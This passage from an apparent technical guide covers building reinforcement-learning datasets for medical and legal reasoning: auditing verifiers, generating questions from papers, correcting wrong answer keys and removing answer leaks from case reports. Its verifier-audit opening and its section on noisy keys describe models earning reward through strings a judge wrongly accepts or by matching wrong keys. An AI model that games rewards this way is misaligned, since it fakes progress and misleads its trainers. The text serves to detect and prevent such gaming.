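### Auditing a verifier during training

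Since a verifier's error rates change as the model changes, a single test before training isn't enough. Huang and colleagues' experiments and the reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi recommend suggest the following routine:

1. Before training, have an expert label a few hundred of the model's own answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts. *Verification Mirage* did this with 100 predictions, 20 from each of five datasets. Record false positives and false negatives separately, and stop if $J$ is close to 0.
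2. Feed the verifier answers that should never pass: an empty string, a single symbol, a confident opening with no answer, the question repeated, and a list of every plausible diagnosis.
3. At each checkpoint, sample about 1,000 training questions and score the model's answers with a stronger judge as well. The warning sign is a training reward that rises while the stronger judge's score stays flat or falls.
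4. Read the accepted answers that the two verifiers disagree on, and look for strings that have suddenly become common. The stronger judge can be fooled too.
5. Repeat the expert labeling at the end, on the trained model's answers.

If the scores diverge, the builder can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training a judge on strings it had wrongly accepted cut false positives from an average of 655 per run to 42. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. In another experiment, using a trusted verifier at every tenth step let a stalled run progress slowly, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

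## Generating questions from textbooks and papers

Exam questions are in limited supply, and a builder can lose half of them when removing the multiple-choice options. Textbooks and research papers contain far more material, and language models can turn it into questions cheaply. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a collection of about 60,000 questions from biomedical abstracts, cost an estimated $600 to make. But an examiner chose the reference answers in an exam, and no examiner has done so for generated questions. Even a perfect verifier rewards the wrong answer if the reference is wrong, so the builder depends on the source passage and any added checks to get the reference right.

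### From passage to question

A full pipeline has seven steps, though many projects skip some of them:

1. Choose passages. The procedure in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) splits textbooks into chapters and discards prefaces, glossaries, indexes and exercises.
2. Extract claims. A model breaks the passage into single statements that make sense on their own.
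3. Write a question that stands alone. The prompt forbids phrases such as "in this study" and asks for definitions of unusual terms.
4. Write the reference answer and, for multiple choice, the distractors.
5. Check the answer against the source. A model reads the passage and answers the question, which survives only if its answer matches the reference.
6. Test whether a model can answer the question without the source.
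7. Have several models vote on the answer.

Strict checks eliminate most candidate questions. In *VeriSciQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions about figures in research papers. They extracted 680,877 claims from paragraphs that discuss a figure, and a model turned these into 261,116 questions. Text-only checks reduced the set to 55,372. A second model then tried to answer each remaining question from the figure and its caption, and this check left 20,272.

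To test whether the checks helped, they trained the same model with supervised learning on about 20,000 questions from each stage. Training on unchecked questions lowered its average test score by 0.37 points. Questions that had passed the text checks raised it by 0.24 points, and fully checked questions raised it by 2.05.

The last check probably helped so much because the question writer worked from the text and the checker from the figure, so they were unlikely to make the same mistake. A text-only pipeline could do something similar by writing a question from a paper's discussion section and checking it against the results, or against another paper.

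The purpose of step 6 depends on what the model is being trained to do. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is for systems that search the literature, so it excludes questions that models could reliably answer from memory. One remaining question is how much two robot-control methods improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. For one method, the answer is 28% over twelve tasks. A system that can find the paper can answer this, but a model without search can't work out the numbers by reasoning, so it would probably learn nothing from the question. When training a model without search, the builder should keep questions that the model can sometimes answer without the source.

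### One abstract, three questions

Suppose the pipeline receives this invented abstract:

> Nitrofurantoin reaches high levels in urine but not in kidney tissue. We reviewed the records of 180 pregnant women who took it for a lower urinary infection. Symptoms returned within a month in 14 of 90 women treated for five days and 8 of 90 treated for seven. Shorter courses may be less effective.

A model could write these questions from it:

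| Question | Reference answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman taking nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection develops a fever and pain in her side. In which organ's tissue is the drug unlikely to reach an adequate level? | The kidney | None |
| How many of the women took nitrofurantoin for seven days? | 90 | Depends on the study's own setup |
| Which course of nitrofurantoin leads to more recurrences in pregnancy, five days or seven? | Five days | Turns "may" into a fact |

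All three could pass step 5, since a model that reads the abstract would probably give these answers. Only the first is worth training on, because it makes sense without the abstract and other sources support its answer.

The third question is the most harmful. A difference of six women could easily be due to chance, and doctors may have prescribed longer courses for different kinds of patients. Training on this question would reward rollouts that answer "five days" and discourage those that explain that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Rewording the question to ask what this study found would make the answer true but turn the question into one about study details.

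The good question came from the background sentence, which repeats textbook material, and the bad one came from the new finding. New findings are the main reason to use papers instead of textbooks, but they are the claims other researchers have had the least time to test.

The sample questions in the *PaperSearchQA* prompt show similar faults. One asks how many injections patients received in the PEACHTREE trial (the answer is two). Another asks for the most effective drug for nerve damage caused by oxaliplatin, a cancer drug, and gives duloxetine as the answer. A single abstract can hardly establish that one drug beats all others. *PaperSearchQA* acknowledges the related problem that an abstract linking one gene to a disease doesn't rule out other genes. Its expert reviewers found such cases rare, and it suggests searching for conflicting papers where such cases are common.

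### Refinement and voting in WildSci

*WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) presents 56,000 questions in nine disciplines, made from open-access papers in *Nature Communications*. A language model read each paper without its figures and wrote three four-option questions. Keyword filters removed questions that referred to figures, tables or detailed results. A model then reworded each question, removed obvious hints, made the reasoning longer and increased the number of options to ten.

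The refinement prompt includes the question, options and explanation, but not the paper. It warns that the supplied answer may be wrong, and it lets the model replace a poor question with a new one on the same topic. The paper may therefore not support the refined answer, and no later step checks whether it does.

The pipeline relies on voting instead. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each answered every question four times, with an extra option for "none of the above" or an unanswerable question. Liu, Nathani and colleagues dropped questions that most responses marked this way, then sorted the rest by how many of the eight responses matched the reference answer. They trained two small models with GRPO, rewarding the right letter. The scores are averages over three multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro):

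| Training questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.52% | 31.80% |
| All eight responses match the reference | 31.78% | 36.25% |
| The majority matches | 30.71% | 35.22% |
| All eight match, without refinement | 28.83% | not tested |

Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, but the model learned this quickly. By step 20, a program could extract an answer from about 95% of responses, and accuracy continued to rise after that. The model may also have become better at eliminating wrong answers, which these tests can't distinguish from improvement in science.

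Refinement added about 3 points on average. The gain was 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, but only 1.0 on GPQA, where questions have four. This fits the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that models do best when the number of options in training matches the test.

### What a vote measures

Voting favors answers that models already tend to give. Suppose a paper reports a true but unfamiliar result, and each of eight independent responses has a 20% chance of choosing it. At least five will choose it only about 1% of the time. If the paper is wrong and each response has an 80% chance of making the same mistake, a majority will confirm the wrong answer 94% of the time. Responses from the same model also aren't independent, so eight votes from two models carry less information than eight votes from eight models.

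The questions that passed the strictest vote were also easier. Liu, Nathani and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, rate samples of 500 questions. It rated 40.8% of the questions with unanimous votes as requiring at least undergraduate knowledge of the field, compared with 59.0% of those where only the majority matched the reference.

Two Gemini models also answered the questions, as a check on the reference answers. Both models gave the same answer, different from the reference, on about 1% of the questions where the vote was unanimous and 9% of those decided by a majority. These disagreements help flag individual answers that may be wrong, but the percentages are not error rates, because Gemini may share the voters' mistakes.

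When the majority voted against the reference answer, Gemini rated 87.4% of the questions as clear and answerable. Either the reference or the majority must be wrong on these, so they are good candidates for expert review. Including them in training barely changed the smaller model's average, which was 30.99% with all three groups combined. Benchmark scores may therefore not reveal many of the wrong reference answers.

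### Questions for a model that can search

*PaperSearchQA* trained models to search 16 million abstracts before answering. GPT-4.1 wrote three questions per abstract and listed synonyms for each answer, so that a verifier could check answers by exact match. It also reworded half of the questions, because the originals often repeated phrases from the abstract. After training, the model scored 57.2% on questions with the original wording and 44.9% on reworded ones, so without the rewording the dataset would have overstated how well the model searches.

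With search but no training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.0% on the project's own test, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 41.6%. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by people, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.5%. The smaller gain on BioASQ suggests that some of the improvement was specific to generated questions.

Training also made the models' behavior more uniform. They increasingly picked out keywords, searched with them, and answered with little discussion of the results. The team suspects this happened because every question asked for a single fact. These questions don't reward the other habits a doctor needs when weighing conflicting studies.

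### Collecting questions from the web and textbooks

Ma and colleagues collected existing questions for their General-Reasoner models instead of generating new ones. They started with about 5 million entries from educational websites and forums, traced them back to the original pages, and kept those with a human-written answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro selected about 1 million with short, checkable answers. After removing easier mathematics questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash try each remaining question eight times and dropped those it always or never got right, which left about 230,000.

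A question passes the lower cutoff if Gemini answers it correctly in at least one of eight attempts, so the cutoff is less strict than a majority vote. It still removes questions that are too hard for Gemini along with the broken ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 39.5% on SuperGPQA after training on the full set, compared with 35.6% after training on only the set's mathematics questions. The full set also gave it better mathematics scores (53.9% against 48.6%), although the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse at mathematics with the full set.

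*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns text that has no short answer into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a passage or worked solution and writes wrong options for filling the gap. The model in training then picks the text that fits. The method produced over 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science, some from textbook answers too long to grade by rule. The tasks were tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving. Adding them to its training data raised its average over 15 benchmarks by 2.27 points, while continuing with the old data alone lowered it by 0.79.

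Lu and colleagues count about 70% of the tasks as effective for another heavily trained model, meaning that it got them right in some rollouts and wrong in others. This is weak evidence, because guessing randomly among nine options in 16 rollouts would give a mix of right and wrong answers 85% of the time. Some gaps are also easy to fill from the surrounding text. In one example about ammonia and copper sulfate, the sentence before the gap mentions that ammonia generates hydroxide, and only one of the four options shown produces hydroxide.

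*ARES* (2026) describes 100,000 open-ended questions generated from pretraining documents in ten domains. Each question has a reference answer and a weighted rubric.

The source also determines which subjects the model practices. *BioAlchemy* reports that computational biology appears in 45% of recent biology papers in the PubMed database but in under 1% of the biology questions in one large textbook collection. Botany appears in 16% of those questions and under 1% of the papers. The project trained Qwen3-8B on generated questions selected to match the mix of topics in PubMed, which raised its average on five biology tests from 33.70% to 41.76%. Training on more even mixes of topics gave averages of 39.36% to 40.41%. None of these runs used a random sample of the generated questions, so the benefit of matching topics remains uncertain.

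### Faults the checks can miss

Checking an answer against its source can't reveal that the source is wrong. A dataset builder can look up retractions automatically, but later trials also contradict findings that no journal retracts, and an appeal court can reverse the judgment behind a legal question. Having models vote on the answer helps only if they have learned the correction. It is safer to require support from a recent review or guideline and to store the date with the question.

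The generator's style can also give away the answer. The *WildSci* prompt suggests making distractors by slightly altering the logic of the correct answer. Suppose the correct option is "lowers blood pressure by widening vessels", and each distractor changes one part: "raises blood pressure by widening vessels", "lowers blood pressure by narrowing vessels" and "lowers heart rate by widening vessels". A model can find the correct option without seeing the question, because that option has the most in common with the others. In *Golden Goose*, a model wrote the distractors but usually not the correct option, so the distractors may stand out, as they probably do in MMLU-Pro. Choices-only tests can detect both cues.

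Human audits of generated questions are still rare. Li and colleagues examined 100 questions from ArXivQA, an earlier set about scientific figures, and found errors in 37. In 19, the question or answer didn't match the figure. Seven were based on a misunderstanding of the figure's purpose, six didn't need the figure, and five needed information that wasn't provided. That rate doesn't apply to questions written from text, which don't carry the risk of misreading a chart. Liu, Wang and colleagues list human quality control of their own set as future work, and the WildSci checks used models. Anyone building medical or legal questions therefore needs experts to measure the error rate. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen questions are wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%.

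## Finding and correcting errors in the answer key

Reference answers written by professional examiners are probably more reliable than generated ones, but some are still wrong. A dataset may store the wrong letter or leave out a figure that the question depends on. Some keys were right when the examiners wrote them but don't match current guidelines, and some questions have two good answers.

### How often experts reject the key

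In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had at least three US physicians check each of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set. The physicians answered the question, judged the key's answer and noted any missing information. The team then repeatedly drew committees of three raters and counted a question as faulty only if all three agreed. By that standard, 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, were faulty: 3.8% lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had several right answers.

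Requiring only a majority vote instead of a unanimous one raised the share of discarded questions to as much as 20.9%. An exam's measured error rate therefore depends on how much agreement its builder requires. Raters agreed less often about wrong answer keys (87.6%) than about missing information (94%).

A faulty question can still have the right answer in its key. Removing the faulty questions raised the accuracy of Google's medical model only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that the model had given the keyed answer to about four-fifths of them. A model can often infer what a missing X-ray would have shown, so a builder should record missing information and wrong keys separately.

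Key errors make up a much larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of the questions themselves. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and a model fails 3% of the remaining questions. If it answers the miskeyed questions correctly, about 64% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which traced 63% of the error cases examined to faults in the benchmarks.

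Questions where models disagree with the key are therefore a good place to look for errors. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong option. If the models had picked at random among three wrong options, at least eight would have agreed on only about 6% of the questions they all missed. The 94 questions deserve review, but the key may still be right, because a tempting distractor or a shared misconception would produce the same pattern.

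A language model that judges answers may correct the key without anyone noticing. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, report that some newer judge models can use their own knowledge to correct poor reference answers. They call this both a benefit and an issue. In training, such a judge can accept a right answer when the key is wrong, but this hides the error from the builder, and the judge may also overrule a correct key.

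### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Medical scores look easy to check because the answer is a number. The LACE score, for example, estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A patient with a four-day stay (4 points), an emergency admission (3), other illnesses (2) and recent emergency visits (2) scores 11.

MedCalc-Bench has 11,100 questions of this kind, 1,047 of them for testing. They cover 55 medical calculators and use patient notes from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched notes with calculators, and GPT-4 extracted the values from each note. Scripts then computed the reference answers. A numeric answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference.

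Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found errors at each of these steps. GPT-4 extracted a physiologically impossible value from one note, apparently because it confused hemoglobin with albumin. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. One question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

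The audit had three phases, each more expensive per question than the last:

1. **Checking the existing answers.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read the note, the question, the reference answer and the record of how the benchmark's makers had derived it. It did this five times per question, and the team flagged an answer if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. This flagged 279 test questions (26.6%), spread over 40 calculators. A physician reviewed seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.
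2. **Recomputing the answers.** The same model saw only the note and the question. It could search the web, run code, or answer "unknown" if the note didn't support a calculation. The team normally accepted a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed, which gave them answers for 887 test questions.
3. **Asking physicians.** Three physicians worked out 50 answers themselves, one physician per question, in most cases without seeing either stored answer. The team had picked these 50 from the questions where the old and new answers differed most.

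In the second phase, 220 new answers differed from the old ones by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown". Those 286 questions are 27.3% of the test set, hence the estimate that at least 27% of the answers are wrong or impossible to compute. The 160 questions without a new answer count as correct in this estimate, although they may well include more errors.

The physicians agreed with 37 of the 50 new answers (74%) and 10 of the 50 old ones (20%). The team chose these questions for their disagreements, so the 20% doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole, but it does suggest that 27% is not a strict minimum. If a fifth of the 286 old answers were acceptable, about 229 errors would remain, or 22% of the test set. The physicians' standard was also looser, since a small whole-number score could be off by one and still count as agreement. After a clinician's review, another team recommended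 removing 10.3% of the test questions.

The first two phases gave almost the same error rate, but this is weak evidence that the rate is correct because both phases used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model misapplied a scoring rule, it could make the same mistake in all ten runs.

The physicians' comments also show why some questions have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and the question doesn't specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on the date of the guideline. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent doses of morphine, and older US guidance, which some states still publish, multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. The current factor is 4.7, so 80 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one.

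### Training on the old and new answers

Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
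| 887 questions, scored against recomputed answers | not given | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The gap on the physicians' 50 questions is 13.5 points, or about seven answers. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which looks narrow for so few questions. Each score is an average over checkpoints from late in training, and the interval seems to reflect variation between them. The uncertainty from having only 50 questions is much larger. Each question also had only one physician, who could have made a mistake or interpreted an unclear note differently from a colleague.

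The gap is also larger than it would be on a typical sample, because these were the questions where the two sets of answers differed most. Physicians mostly rejected the original answers to these questions, and one model had been trained to give those answers. The 887-question test is broader, but it favors the other model, because the same procedure produced both the test's answers and that model's training answers.

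Part of the gap may come from learning when to abstain. The original answers were never "unknown", so the first model got no reward whenever it declined to calculate. The answer is "unknown" for 66 of the 887 test questions, or 7.4%. If the second model got all of these right and the first got none, those questions would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points between the models. The paper doesn't report this split, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better calculation.

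The advantage was about 1 point on MedQA and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench. The experiment is still good evidence that a wrong key changes what a model learns, because the runs differed only in the key. The size of the effect for a bigger model, or for an exam with fewer errors, is unknown.

### Why a wrong key differs from random error

Random verifier errors mostly slow learning down, but a wrong key rejects the right answer to its question every time.

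Suppose the dataset had stored ciprofloxacin as the answer for the pregnant woman with a urinary infection. Of the model's eight rollouts, five choose nitrofurantoin, two choose ciprofloxacin and one chooses ampicillin. The two ciprofloxacin rollouts get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The update pushes the model toward a drug that doctors avoid in pregnancy, and it pushes the same way the next time the question comes up. On this question $J$, the strength of the verifier's signal, is negative, even if its average over the whole dataset looks good.

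If no rollout chooses ciprofloxacin, however, the whole group fails and adds nothing to the update. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference answer an active noisy label if the model can produce it and an inactive noisy label if it can't. Training on active labels teaches the model the wrong answer, while inactive labels waste rollouts.

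The effect of an error in the key depends on how often the model gives the same incorrect answer. If it does so in 1% of its rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight will contain that answer, and at 10%, about 57% will. The update strongly favors a rollout that is the only one in its group to match the key, so an incorrect answer that starts out rare can become common during training.

Whether a wrong key is active or inactive depends partly on the question format. On a multiple-choice question, the model may guess any letter, so a wrong key is likely to be active unless the model is sure of another option. An odd misprint in a short-answer key will usually be inactive. Wrong keys written by a language model are more worrying, because a similar model may make the same mistake.

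Yang and colleagues measured the difference by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they replaced correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three broader tests of science and general knowledge:

| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Broader tests, inactive | Broader tests, active |
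|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the broader tests. Active labels did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than it started. But the method probably exaggerates their effect, because it picked a new wrong answer from the model's own output each time, whereas a real key has one fixed answer for each question, which the model may seldom give.

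### Whether training tolerates wrong keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the conclusion of some earlier papers that wrong answer keys hardly harm reinforcement learning. According to its summary of their main claims, Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose stored answers were supposedly all wrong. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what the same model reached when trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still saw large gains.

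Flipping 40% of the rewards at random still leaves $J$ at 0.2, so the gains that Lv and colleagues saw are unsurprising. Those gains have little bearing on wrong answer keys.

To test the other claim, Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. For some problems, the original key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker failed to recognize an equivalent expression. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists using a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. People checked a final sample of 100 and found no errors by the judge.

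Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower when trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. The gap was 9.0 points on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. Training on the wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers came from the same model's earlier mistakes, and it matched them so easily that its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Someone watching only the reward would therefore have preferred the wrong answer key.

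Five modified training algorithms, including DAPO, didn't solve the problem of wrong answers in the key. When half the answers were wrong, models trained with these algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained with ordinary GRPO on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. The team found errors in 372 of 600 training examples (62%) and corrected them, with one person proposing each correction and another checking it. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy on a corrected test set. This experiment is closer to medicine or law than the mathematics experiment is, because the errors came from people working on ambiguous questions.

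The rebuttal is convincing about the supposedly wrong data, but "destructive" describes extreme cases. When only 10% of the mathematics answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. Training on an exam with 3% wrong keys might cause a smaller loss on average, although Yang and colleagues' results at 10% suggest that active labels in a small dataset can cause a larger one. Even when the average loss is small, the model can learn a few harmful errors, such as recommending the wrong drug for pregnant patients, that would hardly affect its score on a general benchmark.

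### Letting the model correct its own key

Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement, corrects the answer key during training. After the first few passes through the data, it replaces a question's stored answer with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of rollouts is rising and it was also the most common in earlier passes. This works because practice on correctly labeled questions also improves the model on mislabeled ones. With half the labels wrong, the method raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong labels were active and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were inactive.

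The method is riskier for medical facts. In mathematics, better reasoning on other problems can lead the model to the right answer, but reasoning can't reveal that a guideline changed last year. Suppose the key has the new methadone factor and the model always uses the old one. Every rollout gets zero, so that question's rewards don't discourage the old factor. If the old factor's share rises for some other reason, the method replaces a correct key with an outdated answer. For medical facts, the proposed replacements are better used as a list for experts to review.

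### Spending experts' time on disagreements

The MedCalc-Bench audit gives a good model for other datasets, with a few changes. It used one language model throughout, and its physicians never checked questions on which the old and new answers agreed. A fuller procedure would be:

1. Save a fixed version of the dataset, and record the source and date of each reference answer. MedCalc-Bench has had several releases since November 2025, and results from different releases aren't comparable.
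2. Have experts answer a random sample of about 200 questions without seeing the key. This estimates the overall error rate, which a sample of disagreements can't do.
3. Have at least two models from different developers answer every question several times, also without the key. Let them search current guidelines and answer "unknown".
4. Sort the questions. Those where the models agree with each other but not with the key go to experts first. Those where the models disagree among themselves come next, since many will be ambiguous or incomplete.
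5. Sample rollouts from the model to be trained. Within each group, move a question up if the model sometimes gives the suspect reference answer, because that label would be active. If the model never gives it, the question can wait or stay out of the training set.
6. Give each disputed question to two experts who work separately and see the key only after answering. Ask them to record whether the key is wrong or outdated, whether information is missing, or whether several answers are acceptable. A third expert settles disagreements.
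7. Look for a common cause. If a faulty script produced one wrong score, recompute every answer that came from it.
8. Have experts check a random sample of questions where the models and the key agreed, since all of them may share an outdated belief.
9. During training, log each case in which a judge model accepts an answer that differs clearly from the reference, and add these questions to the experts' list.

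Experts may need to review only a small share of the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal's strict criterion selects a question when all twelve models miss it and at least eight agree on another answer. It selected 3% of their questions, and at that rate MedQA's 10,178 training questions would yield about 310 for review. A looser criterion would catch more errors but take more of the experts' time. The random sample from step 8 can show whether the strict criterion misses too many errors.

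## Leaked answers and memorized exam questions

A model can sometimes earn the reward without solving the problem, even when the answer key is correct. The question may contain its own answer, as when a case report names the diagnosis or the drug that treats it. The person who wrote up the facts may have known the outcome when choosing which ones to include. The question and its answer may also have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

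### Answers left in a case report

Published case reports are a popular source of diagnostic questions because each one ends with a diagnosis. But doctors write them afterwards, so the answer tends to turn up early. Here is an invented report with the leaks in bold:

> A 72-year-old woman had had a headache for three weeks. Her scalp was tender and her jaw hurt when she chewed. Her ESR, a blood marker of inflammation, was 95 mm/h. **We suspected temporal arteritis** and **started prednisolone, 60 mg a day**. **The headache was gone within two days.** **A biopsy showed giant cells in the artery wall.**

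Suppose the question asks for the most likely diagnosis at the first visit, and the reference answer is "giant cell arteritis". A search for that phrase finds nothing, because the report uses the older name. A list of synonyms catches the name but leaves the steroid, the quick recovery and the biopsy. The repaired version stops where the doctor had to decide:

> A 72-year-old woman has had a headache for three weeks. Her scalp is tender and her jaw hurts when she chews. Her ESR is 95 mm/h. What is the most likely diagnosis?

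Many published filters look only for the name of the diagnosis. *VeriDx* (2026) describes asking a model whether the text directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and deleting the phrase if it does. The prompt in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) also covers synonyms, abbreviations and tentative mentions such as "rule out X". Neither rule would remove indirect clues to the diagnosis, such as the mention of prednisolone.

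*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on cases from recorded meetings where cancer specialists decide on treatment. For each statement, a model checks whether anyone could have known it at the time of the decision. This removes the results of an operation that the specialists were about to approve, and phrases such as "finasteride was initiated", which give away the chosen drug. Earlier treatments stay, since the specialists knew about them. The model may only delete from the case text, so it can't invent a normal test result to fill a gap. Statements whose timing is unclear also stay, so some leaks probably remain.

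Deleting the name of a diagnosis is safer than replacing it with a placeholder. *MMRareBench* (2026) describes using a placeholder, along with removing titles, abstracts and conclusions. When Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tried placeholders on hospital summaries in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, a text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5% because the placeholder itself had become a clue. Deleting the words avoided this problem.

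Cutting a case report to hide the answer can also remove facts needed to reach it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, started with 98,994 case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the doctors had discussed several diagnoses. A model then looked for the point in each report where a reader has enough information to reason but hasn't yet seen the answer. After quality scoring, a second model flagged questions that revealed the diagnosis or lacked the facts needed to reach it, which left 14,489. Physicians reviewed 100 of these and judged the diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonably inferable in 92%. The team acknowledges that some questions still give the answer away and that others can't be solved.

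The paper's printed example seems unsolvable. A 47-year-old woman has a small breast mass, a biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer), and the text ends with her decision to have a mastectomy. The reference answer is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumor. According to the reasoning supplied with the case, doctors recognize this tumor by cells that resemble those of oil glands, but the question doesn't mention any such cells. A model could hardly work out the answer from the question, though one that had read the article might remember the diagnosis, which is in the article's title.

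### Facts chosen by someone who knew the outcome

The repaired headache question no longer contains its answer, but every finding in it points to arteritis. The report's author knew the diagnosis and probably left out whatever turned out not to matter. A note from the patient's arrival might read:

> Headache for three weeks, worse at night. Neck pain for years. New glasses last month. Takes ibuprofen. Blood pressure 158/90, temperature 37.1°C.

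Deleting text from the report cannot produce this note, because the report never included these details. The builder needs records written at the time, ideally the doctor's notes from before the test results came back.

Zhu, Li and Mao measured how much the source matters, using emergency admissions at one US hospital. Four open models read different texts about the same 1,053 patients and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

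| Text | Accuracy | Accuracy with diagnosis words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Model-written summary that passed a leak filter | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting diagnosis words lowered every score but barely changed the gaps between them. The most informative words included symptoms such as "melena" (black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut). Rewriting the triage version as a narrative raised its score by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the difference.

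Some of the gap comes from legitimate information. The hospital database has no doctor's notes from the time of arrival, so the triage version lacks the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps of 14 and 20 points as upper limits on the effect of hindsight. In a repeat with other patients from the same database, the gaps were 11 and 18 points.

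Six models that could order tests also scored higher with the later texts, by 7 points for the summaries and 12.5 for the discharge histories, but their ranking barely changed. A benchmark whose texts contain hindsight may therefore still compare models fairly. Hindsight is a worse problem in training, where models would be rewarded for matching revealing words to diagnoses.

Court judgments have a similar flaw, because judges set out the facts to explain a decision they have already made. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Models read a description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other outcome. A language model wrote the summaries from the judgments and was told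 to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legal experts found outcome-revealing language in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%).

To see what such language contributes, the team used a simple classifier based on 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of these as possible leaks, including "claimant failed to". The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes:

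| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed for the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51, so the flagged phrases alone were enough to beat them. But retraining without those phrases lowered the model's score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if builders audit them, because the model can find legal signal once the leaks are gone. Ovcharov goes further, citing the study as a case where deleting a cue left the measurement intact.

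Another, less reassuring explanation for the small loss is that removing phrases doesn't undo the judge's selection of facts. In the hospital study, the gap survived a similar deletion. The list of phrases is also rough, since DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53% of the 30 phrases checked. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which both sides know before the hearing. The 56.07 may therefore overstate what leaks alone can achieve.

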